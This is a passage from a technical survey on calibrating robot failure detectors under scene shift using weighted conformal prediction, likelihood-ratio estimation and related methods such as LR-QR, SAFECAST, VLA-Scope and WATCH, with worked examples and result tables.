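Overfitting has a different effect if the calibration rollouts were not part of the classifier's training data. If nothing has changed between calibration and deployment, an overfitted classifier labels these rollouts almost at random. In the extreme case, about half get a weight of 19 and the rest get 0.053. The alarm still works, but the threshold depends on a random half of the calibration set.

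### Weights from a shorter description

The simplest remedy is to estimate the ratio for a summary Z of the image, such as brightness and the number of objects, or a few directions in the embedding. Logistic regression needs far fewer rollouts with two inputs than with 1,000, and it can't use the wallpaper to tell the samples apart if the summary leaves it out.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, analyzes the effect of replacing the scene X with a summary Z. The correct weight for a summary value z is the average of w(x) over the source scenes with that value. Averaging never makes the weights less even, so 1 + χ², the factor by which uneven weights reduce the effective size of a large calibration set, never rises, though an infinite threshold can still become more common in small samples. The drawback is that a covariate shift in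 X may not be a covariate shift in Z. The false-alarm rate is at most α plus the *leakage*, which measures how much the distribution of scores changes between source and new scenes among rollouts with the same summary.

The slippery tables described earlier had this effect. They looked like ordinary tables, and increasing their share raised the false-alarm rate from 7% to 13%. If Z is only the lighting, clutter can have the same effect, even though it is visible in the camera images.

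The leakage is zero if either the full ratio or the distribution of scores depends on the image only through the summary. The summary can therefore leave out features that didn't shift and features that don't affect the score. Omitting a feature can cause leakage only if the feature both shifted and affects the score, and even then the effects of several such features can cancel.

A more detailed summary of the images can be worse when the effects of two changes cancel. Suppose the new kitchens are more cluttered, which raises the scores, and also better lit, which lowers them by the same amount. The unweighted threshold is then right, but weights based on lighting alone would lower it and cause false alarms.

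Pournaderi tested a one-number summary in simulations with 40 covariates and 500 calibration points. The chosen direction came from a regression on separate training data and captured almost everything that affected the outcome. The table shows the results for a large shift, with an error target of 10%:

| Weights | Average error rate | Infinite thresholds | Repetitions with an error rate above 15% |
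|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 0% | 100% |
| All 40 covariates, exact | 6.9% | 37.8% | 6% |
| All 40 covariates, capped at 20 | 10.8% | 0% | 21% |
| One-number summary, exact | 7.7% | 8.0% | 7% |

The summary still had this advantage when Pournaderi estimated the weights from 2,000 unlabeled examples on each side. Estimation error caused a total variation distance of 0.017 for the summary and 0.149 for all 40 covariates.

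A robot's failure score is already fixed, so its engineers would use the version of the method that applies the summary only to the weights. In that version, the summary must capture the directions in the embedding along which the scores of successful rollouts vary. Pournaderi estimates such directions from labeled source data, but even with 2,000 training examples and 40 covariates, the estimated direction was off by about 19 degrees and coverage was about one percentage point below target. The estimate would be much worse with only a few dozen successful rollouts and 1,000 features. Choosing directions at random would also work poorly, because eight random directions in a 40-dimensional space retain on average only a fifth of the shift and a fifth of the signal.

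To measure the leakage, engineers need either the full ratio, which they were trying to avoid estimating, or labeled rollouts from the new scenes. With labels, they could compare several summaries, but the guarantee for that comparison is weak. With five candidates and 50 labeled successes, the chosen rule could still be 46 percentage points further from the target than the best candidate under the guarantee. Selection worked much better in Pournaderi's experiments, staying within two points of the target.

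### Classifier scores as the summary

Meghrazi and Li study backward conformal prediction, which fixes the number of labels in a prediction set and estimates how often the true label is missing. They summarize each image by the sorted list of the classifier's own scores, one for each possible label, and estimate the ratio from this list instead of the image. For CIFAR-10-C, the list has only ten numbers.

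The reduction result shows that these weights preserve the guarantees if, among images with the same sorted scores, the true label has the same probability of ranking first, second and so on in the old and new data. Otherwise, the *reliability shift*, the average change in the miss rate among images with the same sorted scores, can bias the estimate. This shift is positive when a model stays confident on corrupted images but is wrong more often.

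The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated miss rate for sets with one label.

| Network | Corruptions | True miss rate | No weights | Embedding weights | Score weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not walls | 23.6% | 14.7 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary | Walls | 77.0% | 68.1 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Corruption-resistant | Not walls | 7.9% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Corruption-resistant | Walls | 17.4% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

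Across both networks and sets of one to three labels, score weights gave a better average estimate of the miss rate than embedding weights in 71 of 90 settings. But they still underestimated it in 62 of the 90. Meghrazi and Li used the test labels to approximate the reliability shift, and this approximation closely tracked the remaining error.

Their test of weighted conformal thresholds is closer to failure detection, and the results were worse. They used score weights to set thresholds so that the sets contained at most two labels on average. Excluding the walls, the error rate stayed within its limit in only 1 of 12 settings for the ordinary network and 4 of 9 for the corruption-resistant one. A summary that improves an estimate of average performance may still be too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

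### The failure score as the summary

Given these results, the rollout score itself seems like a good summary for a robot. The score is a single number, so the ratio is easy to estimate, and it contains everything about the scene that affects the threshold. Rollouts with the same score trivially have the same distribution of scores, so the leakage among successes is zero.

A failure detector is calibrated only on successful rollouts, so weights estimated from unlabeled rollouts are correct only if the success rate changes by the same factor at every score in the new scene. The image experiments didn't require this condition because their calibration data included the model's mistakes.

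The rollout score usually violates the condition when the mix of successes and failures changes. In the earlier example, the policy succeeds in 90% of easier scenes and 30% of harder ones, and the two types are equally common in the source environments. Suppose 10% of successes and 80% of failures have high scores in both types of scene. The distribution of scores among successes is then the same everywhere, so the old threshold needs no correction. At α = 10%, with a very large calibration set, it flags exactly the high scores.

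If harder scenes make up 80% of the new ones, the overall success rate falls from 60% to 42%, and the share of rollouts with high scores rises from 38% to 50.6%. A calibration success with a high score then gets a weight of 0.506/0.38 = 1.33, and one with a low score gets 0.494/0.62 = 0.80. The weighted threshold therefore rises, although the successes haven't changed. The table assumes that successes and failures have the same distribution of scores within each score range.

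| Share of harder scenes | Success rate | False-alarm rate with score weights | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unchanged) | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 42% | 6.4% | 51% |
| 100% | 30% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 0% | 90% | 16% | 81% |

The more often the robot fails, the more failures the detector misses. If the scenes get easier, the false-alarm rate exceeds its target. The error comes entirely from the choice of summary, because this is an exact covariate shift in scene type and weights based on scene type would not have moved the threshold.

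### Telescoping ratio estimation

Telescoping keeps the full covariate and is meant to estimate its ratio more accurately. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) use the term *density chasm* for cases where a classifier is almost perfectly accurate but estimates the ratio poorly. In their experiments, this typically happened when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats.

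Their method replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. It pairs a new example x₀ with a source example x_m and blends them into intermediate examples,

x_k = √(1 − a_k²) x₀ + a_k x_m,

where a_k rises from 0 to 1. A classifier for each pair of neighboring steps estimates the ratio between them. If p_k is the distribution at step k, the full ratio is the product

p₀(x)/p_m(x) = [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] × [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] × … × [p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x)].

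For a robot, the intermediate examples would be blends of two kitchen images or of their embeddings. Nobody would have to run the robot in these blended scenes, because the ratio depends only on X.

Telescoping can be much more accurate than a single classifier. In a one-dimensional test with one very narrow and one broad normal distribution, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. In a 320-dimensional test, telescoping remained accurate up to about 80 nats, while the single classifier failed above 20.

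Each classifier trains on two neighboring steps, but the ratios are all multiplied at the same x, so every classifier needs to be accurate there. An image of a new kitchen looks very different from the examples used to train the classifiers near the source end of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this mismatch but called for more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can cause significant errors, and proposes training one classifier to distinguish the source, the target and all the intermediate distributions at once. *Classification Diffusion Models* reports that telescoping still fails on image datasets more complicated than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are much simpler than kitchen images.

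For weighted conformal prediction there is a more basic problem. The factor 1 + χ² equals the average of w over the new scenes, which is at least e raised to the average of log w. The effective sample size of a large calibration set is therefore at most

M/e^KL.

At a divergence of 20 nats, the effective sample size of M calibration rollouts is M divided by 485 million. For 500 rollouts to have an effective sample size of at least 50, the divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats. Telescoping solves the estimation problem for very large shifts, but under those shifts even the correct weights would keep the detector from raising any alarms.

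A better estimator might still help when the shift is moderate and rollouts are few. In the example with 100 shifted features, the divergence is only 2 nats, but 100 rollouts from each place would probably be perfectly separable. A better estimator could improve the weights in that case, but even exact weights would reduce 500 calibration rollouts to the equivalent of about nine.

### Learning a threshold function without the ratio

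*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (LR-QR; Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses labeled source data and unlabeled data from both places to learn a function h(x) that gives a threshold for each covariate, without estimating the ratio as a separate step.

The starting point is the *pinball loss*, whose minimum is a quantile. For a threshold c and a score s, it is

ℓ(c, s) = (1 − α)(s − c) if s ≥ c, and α(c − s) if s < c.

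Its slope in c is 1{s ≤ c} − (1 − α), where 1{s ≤ c} is 1 if the score is within the threshold and 0 otherwise. Write E_P for an average over the source environments and E_Q for one over the new scenes. If the ratio w were known, the engineers could use thresholds of the form κw(x) and choose the number κ that minimizes the average source loss. At the minimum the slope is zero:

E_P[w(X) × (1{S ≤ κw(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0.

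Multiplying by w turns an average over the source environments into an average over the new scenes, so exactly 1 − α of the new scores are within their thresholds.

Since w is unknown, the method looks for a function h that has a low pinball loss and is also close to a multiple of w. The squared distance between βh and w, for some number β, expands to

E_P[(βh − w)²] = E_P[β²h²] − 2E_Q[βh] + E_P[w²].

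The last term doesn't depend on h or β. The other two need only unlabeled data, as in least-squares importance fitting. Adding them to the pinball loss with a strength λ gives the objective

L(h, β) = E_P[ℓ(h(X), S)] + λ(E_P[β²h(X)²] − 2E_Q[βh(X)]).

Suppose h can be any linear function of an embedding, w is one of those functions, and the data are unlimited. At the minimum, a small change of h in the direction of w doesn't change L, and neither does a small change of β. Combining the two conditions gives

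P(score above threshold in the new scenes) = α − 2λβ E_P[(βh − w)²],

which is at most α when β is positive. For a failure detector, the pinball loss would use successful source rollouts only, and the squared term would use all source rollouts, including failures. Under covariate shift, the false-alarm rate then still stays at or below α, by the same cancellation that allowed engineers to estimate weights from unlabeled rollouts.

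The image experiment used RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells that each received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments, which differ in lighting and in how the cells look, much as rooms differ in lighting and appearance. A network was trained on 37 of the experiments to identify the treatment. Each of the other 14 served in turn as the new environment, while the remaining 13 supplied the calibration data. Half of the new environment's images were used as unlabeled data and half as the test set. The target coverage was 90%, and the results were averaged over 50 random splits.

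| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust method | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Robust method for worst-case shifts | 5.25 points |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 points |

Weighting by logistic regression on the network's embedding removed only a quarter of the error of ordinary conformal prediction. LR-QR removed 71%, with prediction sets of similar size. This is good evidence that LR-QR works better with image embeddings than weights from a domain classifier do.

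LR-QR still needs the old and new scenes to overlap. If the wallpaper perfectly separates them, the ratio w doesn't exist and the guarantee fails. If w exists but isn't a linear function of the embedding, the false-alarm rate can exceed α. A ratio with sharp peaks may be far from any linear function.

The method also needs enough labeled calibration data. With 100 successes and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, a linear threshold function can pass exactly through all 100 scores. The pinball loss is then zero, but the thresholds provide little information about the next rollout. The penalty discourages such a fit, but at a fixed λ, halving the finite-sample error in Joshi and colleagues' guarantee takes 16 times as much data of every kind.

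A stronger penalty also affects which failures the detector misses. As λ grows, the threshold becomes roughly proportional to w(x). It stays finite, unlike the weighted conformal threshold, but it is still highest in the scenes with the largest ratios, so a failure there needs a higher score to be detected.

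## Robot tests under scene shift and alternatives to reweighting

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the full reweighting procedure on a robot. Such a study would estimate the likelihood ratio from unlabeled rollouts, reweight successful calibration rollouts, and count how often a failure detector flags successes in new scenes. The available evidence comes from experiments that include some of these steps and from robot studies that handle new scenes in other ways.

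### The closest tests of reweighting

Mittal and Gupta's Franka experiment used real robot data and estimated weights, but its scores were a world model's prediction errors. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reweights whole trajectories. Its classifier is a logical rule about how a system should move over time, and its score measures how clearly a trajectory satisfies or breaks the rule.

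They estimate the ratio from distances. If a trajectory lies close to deployment trajectories and far from training ones, trajectories like it are probably more common in deployment. With an embedding of p numbers, the weight is

(distance to the k-th nearest training trajectory / distance to the k-th nearest deployment trajectory)^p.

With an exponent of p = 64, a 10% error in one distance changes the weight by a factor of about 450, so the weights need a cap. Wang and colleagues use one and report fewer errors under shift on their trajectory datasets.

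Their problem is easier than failure detection in two ways. The trajectory X alone determines whether the rule is satisfied, so the label given X can't change. X is also complete, whereas a failure detector doesn't have the full trajectory until the rollout is over.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calibrates only on harmless examples, as a failure detector calibrates only on successful rollouts, and reweights them after a monitor detects a shift. However, every test example after the shift was harmful, so the test has no counterpart to successful rollouts in a new scene. The method also uses the largest calibration score as the threshold when the correct threshold would be infinite.

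### An unweighted threshold in altered scenes

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested failure detection without reweighting. They made four copies of a VLA with small random changes to its parameters. The failure score is the disagreement between the actions planned by the copies and the original. This disagreement should be small where the training data determined the policy's behavior well.

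For each group of ten simulated tasks, they set a conformal threshold at α = 5% from 50 successful rollouts. They applied the same threshold to versions of the tasks with moved objects, different surroundings or altered object appearance. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

With moved objects, balanced accuracy was 90.2% in one group of tasks, so the false-alarm rate was at most 19.6%. In another group, balanced accuracy was 61.3%, while four competing scores reached 49.5–50.9%. A detector that flags everything or nothing has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so one can't tell from balanced accuracy whether the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. Lee and Har limit the guarantee to successes under the original conditions.

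### Adding altered scenes to the calibration set

SAFECAST, a detector by Rajaprakash and colleagues, changes the data instead of reweighting it. It builds on SAFE's hidden-state probe and time-varying threshold. The team alters the original scenes or instructions, runs the frozen policy again, and adds the new rollouts to the probe's training set, the calibration set, or both.

The tests in the LIBERO simulator added distractor objects and paraphrased instructions. The detectors were tested on 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, which has a wider range of changes. Of the two policies, π0 succeeded in 64.3% of these rollouts and OpenVLA in 28.8%. The tests on a real Franka arm used π0 and a variant called π0-FAST, with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions.

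Their main results are averages over nine values of α from 10% to 90%. The table shows F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Setting | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | New calibration only | New training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
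| π0, real robot | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.448 | 0.584 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, and most of the gain in F1 came from training. But for π0 on the real robot, a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored higher than any of the others. An average over thresholds also can't show whether a detector met a particular false-alarm target, and few engineers would run a robot at α = 50%.

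The detailed results allow an estimate of the false-alarm rate for π0 in simulation. The test set had 860 failures and 1,546 successes. If a detector catches every failure,

F1 = 2 × 860 / (2 × 860 + number of false alarms).

Rajaprakash and colleagues report that π0's detectors did catch every failure under nearly all settings, and their ROC results agree with this at the values of α below. SAFE's F1 of 0.807 at α = 10% then implies about 411 false alarms, or 27% of successes. The same calculation gives these false-alarm rates:

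| Target α | SAFE | New calibration only | New training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 39% | 41% |

SAFECAST cut the excess substantially but didn't eliminate it. At α = 2%, its false-alarm rate was about 7%, compared with 15% for SAFE.

The results for OpenVLA were worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, up to the point reached at each α. Since the detection rate can't exceed 1, this area can't exceed the false-alarm rate at that point. With both changes, the area was 0.313 at α = 20% and 0.483 at α = 30%, so the false-alarm rates were at least 31% and 48%. The same detector had the largest average area in the main comparison.

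### The effect of calibration alone

Changing only the calibration set is the test most similar to reweighting, because it moves the threshold without changing the failure score. For π0 in simulation, this reduced false alarms from 27% to about 15% at α = 10%. But at α = 2% and 5%, it lowered F1 in all four settings. On the real robot at α = 5%, F1 fell from 0.153 to 0.128 for π0 and from 0.594 to 0.581 for π0-FAST.

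This is probably because successes in altered scenes have higher scores, so adding them raises the threshold and the detector misses more failures. Adding altered rollouts to the retrained probe's calibration set also lowered F1 at α = 5%, from 0.413 to 0.244 for π0 and from 0.731 to 0.641 for π0-FAST. Weighting would also raise the threshold if the new scenes are harder.

The real-robot calibration sets were also very small, with 14 original successes and 9 altered ones for π0. With 14 successes, the ordinary conformal guarantee can't support a target below 1/15 (about 6.7%), so it wouldn't cover the results at 2% and 5% even without a shift.

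Adding altered rollouts amounts to choosing the weights by hand. The simulated calibration set for π0 had 45 original successes and 53 altered ones, or 54% altered. The ordinary guarantee would apply if the new scenes had the same mix, but nothing in the method makes this likely. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that performance may still drop under changes absent from the altered rollouts. Adding changes in lighting, table texture and sentence structure to the pool generally gave worse results than using only distractors and paraphrases.

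Unlike weighting, altered rollouts provide calibration data from kinds of scenes that the source environments lacked. Engineers could therefore add these rollouts to create overlap, then estimate weights to correct the mix of scenes.

The SAFECAST recordings might be enough to test this combination. Distinguishing a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% rate takes about 150 independent successful rollouts (for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power), and π0 had 1,546 successes on LIBERO-Plus. The main obstacle would be limited overlap, because the calibration rollouts contain distractors and paraphrases but not all the changes in LIBERO-Plus.

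### Using the type of shift to predict failure

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the failure predictor the predicted type of shift as an input. One classifier uses the first image and the instruction to decide whether conditions have changed, and another assigns the change to one of seven types: background, camera, language, light, noise, layout or robot. A logistic regression then predicts failure from the shift type, the robot's actions so far and an average of the VLA's hidden states.

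The test used 1,400 altered OpenVLA rollouts, 751 of them successful, and held out one of ten tasks at a time. The classifier identified the type of change correctly in 91% of cases. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes, so the type helps estimate the risk of failure but doesn't determine whether a given rollout fails.

After 60 actions, the detector's ROC-AUC (the probability that a failing rollout had a higher score than a successful one) was 0.850. The better of two SAFE detectors reached 0.806, and ActProbe, which monitors actions, reached 0.813. The shift type contributed little to the detector's result. Adding the type to a predictor based on actions alone raised the ROC-AUC from 0.776 to 0.791, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.850.

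VLA-Scope uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 with no conformal calibration. At the 60th action, 12.5% of successful rollouts were above the threshold, but 50.7% had crossed it at least once by then. A robot that stops at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of the otherwise successful rollouts.

The predicted type could also serve as a low-dimensional covariate for calibration. Even the camera category had 45 successes, more than the 19 needed for a separate conformal threshold at α = 5%. Separate thresholds would not need a likelihood ratio, but they would need labeled rollouts for every type and would assume that new changes belong to the known types and resemble earlier examples of them.

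### A strong score with frequent warnings

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the images the policy received but not the simulated objects or their physics. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes.

A linear probe on the policy's hidden states learned to recognize the steps just before a failure. Among failed episodes with the rectangle, its ROC-AUC was 0.972. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image to imitate camera jitter, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.689 without retraining. Even the 0.972 doesn't measure prediction in unfamiliar scenes, because the training and test episodes had the same tasks, starting states and random seed.

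The probe also interrupted normal operation often. The threshold was the 95th percentile of individual step scores in unaltered episodes. Warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, but they started 3.32 times per episode on average, even though Mahato and Ren measured this on the same episodes used to set the threshold. A detector can therefore rank moments well and still have a threshold that triggers alarms too often to be useful.

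In a third visual change, none of the 100 episodes with altered colors failed. This is odd because 43 of the 100 unaltered episodes did, and it is a reason to be cautious when comparing the conditions.

### Scores that ignore the background

Choosing a score that changes less between scenes also reduces the need for weights. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the gripper and the relevant objects and discards the rest of the image. Its simpler score adds each object's distance from its path in successful demonstrations to a measure of how unusually the objects move relative to each other.

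On two datasets, the correlation between alarms and actual failures was 0.68 and 0.64 after calibration, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest competing method. The score uses paths in image coordinates, so moving the camera would probably affect it, but new wallpaper should have little effect as long as the tracking works. Rolland and colleagues call their error level approximate because they use a quantile without the finite-sample correction.

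### Allowing for a limited change in the scores

None of these robot methods has a guarantee for new scenes. Weighted conformal prediction has one, but it fails if successful rollouts with the same x score differently in the new scenes than in the old ones. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) extends the guarantee to cases where this difference is limited. Its method, weighted robust conformal prediction, uses weights to correct for the shift in x and raises the threshold to allow for the change in scores.

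Suppose that for every x, the KL divergence of the new score distribution from the old one is at most ρ. A threshold that would flag a share a of successes if only the mix of scenes changed could then flag a larger share r, as long as

r log(r/a) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − a)) ≤ ρ.

The engineers set r to the target α, solve for the smaller value a, and use the weighted quantile at level 1 − a. For ρ = 0.01, a is 6.3% when the target is 10% and 2.5% when the target is 5%. If they limit the total variation distance instead, a = α − ρ.

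Correcting the visible shift separately makes a large difference. When dim rooms go from 20% to 60% of successes, the KL divergence is 0.38. A method that guarded against every change of that size would have to aim for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% to guarantee one of at most 10%, which takes more than 1,100 calibration rollouts.

Ai and Ren found the same pattern in simulations with 50 covariates. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both had less than 90% coverage, while a robust method that didn't separate the shifts often returned infinite intervals. Their own method had almost exactly 90% coverage when they gave it the true ρ of 0.01. The simulated change raised the frequency of large errors from 6.3% to 10%, the largest increase that a change of this size can cause.

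Engineers don't know ρ for a new kitchen. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound from a few labeled examples or computing results for several values. A safe value can require hundreds of rollouts. Suppose that, among successful rollouts that start from the same image, the share with slippery tables rises from 10% to 40%, and the engineers know this but not how slipperiness affects the scores. They would need ρ = 0.31, which would lower a 10% target to about 0.18% and require about 570 rollouts even if all weights were equal.

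Estimated weights still cause errors, and the robust correction can magnify them. For example, at α = 10% and ρ = 0.01, a total variation distance of one percentage point between the surrogate environment and the new scenes can add 1.25 points to the false-alarm rate.

For a failure detector, ρ also doesn't capture every change in the relation between x and the outcome. In the earlier two-scene example, a lower success rate in easier scenes raised the false-alarm rate to 14%. The true ρ was still zero, because the scores of successful rollouts hadn't changed within either type of scene.

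### Monitoring whether the weights still fit

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumptions during deployment instead of allowing for their failure in advance. If covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the randomized weighted p-values of successive cases are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A long run of low p-values suggests that at least one assumption is false.

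WATCH measures this evidence by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where it chooses ε between −1 and 1 before seeing p. A negative ε is a bet on low p-values. If the p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages 1 whatever the choice of ε, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the robot operates.

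This alarm signals a problem with the calibration, not with an individual rollout. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs X, helps identify the cause. If both monitors go off, the new inputs are probably too different from the calibration inputs for the weights to correct. If only the first, weighted monitor goes off, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and small images. On three tabular datasets, WATCH took an average of 121 to 183 cases to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, while directly tracking the error rate of the same weighted predictions took 514 to 985. In tests with mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as a version without weights.

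Using WATCH to monitor a failure detector's false-alarm rate would require labels showing which rollouts succeeded. If a person confirms 20 successes a day, confirming 150 cases takes more than a week. Detecting a small change could take much longer. For example, if the share of successes with p ≤ 0.05 doubles from 5% to 10% and the other p-values stay evenly spread, WATCH with c = 100 would need about 1,300 successes to raise an alarm, even with the best choice of ε.

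A betting rule aimed at false alarms would be faster. The guarantee holds for any rule whose factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. One such rule multiplies the wealth by 2 when p ≤ 0.05 and by 0.947 otherwise, and it would need about 220 successes on average.

Extreme weights can disable this monitor too. If a domain classifier separates old and new scenes so well that the new rollout has 99% of the total weight, the p-value nearly equals the random number U, regardless of the failure score. The wealth then barely grows, even if the weights are badly wrong.

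### Comparison with reweighting

The next table compares these methods. A cruder option is to calibrate on source data at level α/B, which requires no estimated weights but requires a known upper bound B on the likelihood ratio.

| Method | Data needed beyond the source calibration set | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost in missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabeled images or rollouts from the new scenes | Covariate shift, overlap, accurate weights | False-alarm rate at most α plus the effect of weight errors | Higher in harder scenes; every failure where the threshold is infinite |
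| SAFECAST | Labeled rollouts in altered scenes | The alterations resemble the new scenes | None in new scenes | Altered calibration data lowered F1 at α = 2% and 5% |
| VLA-Scope | Labeled successes and failures under each type of shift | New changes belong to known types | None | 16% of failures had not crossed the threshold by the 60th action |
| Weighted robust conformal prediction | Unlabeled data, plus labels or judgment to choose ρ | Overlap, accurate weights for successes, score changes within ρ | Like weighting, but also covers score changes within ρ | Higher than with weighting alone, and grows with ρ |
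| WATCH | A stream of confirmed successes | None beyond those it tests | Probability at most 1/c of ever rejecting correct assumptions | No direct cost, but a bad threshold stays in use until the alarm |

The labels needed to estimate ρ or run WATCH could also be used to recalibrate. Recalibrating takes only 19 successes at α = 5%, while WATCH typically needed more than 100 cases to detect a problem. Recalibrating is therefore simpler for a robot that stays in one kitchen, but monitoring the weights makes more sense for a fleet that collects a few successes in each of many kitchens.
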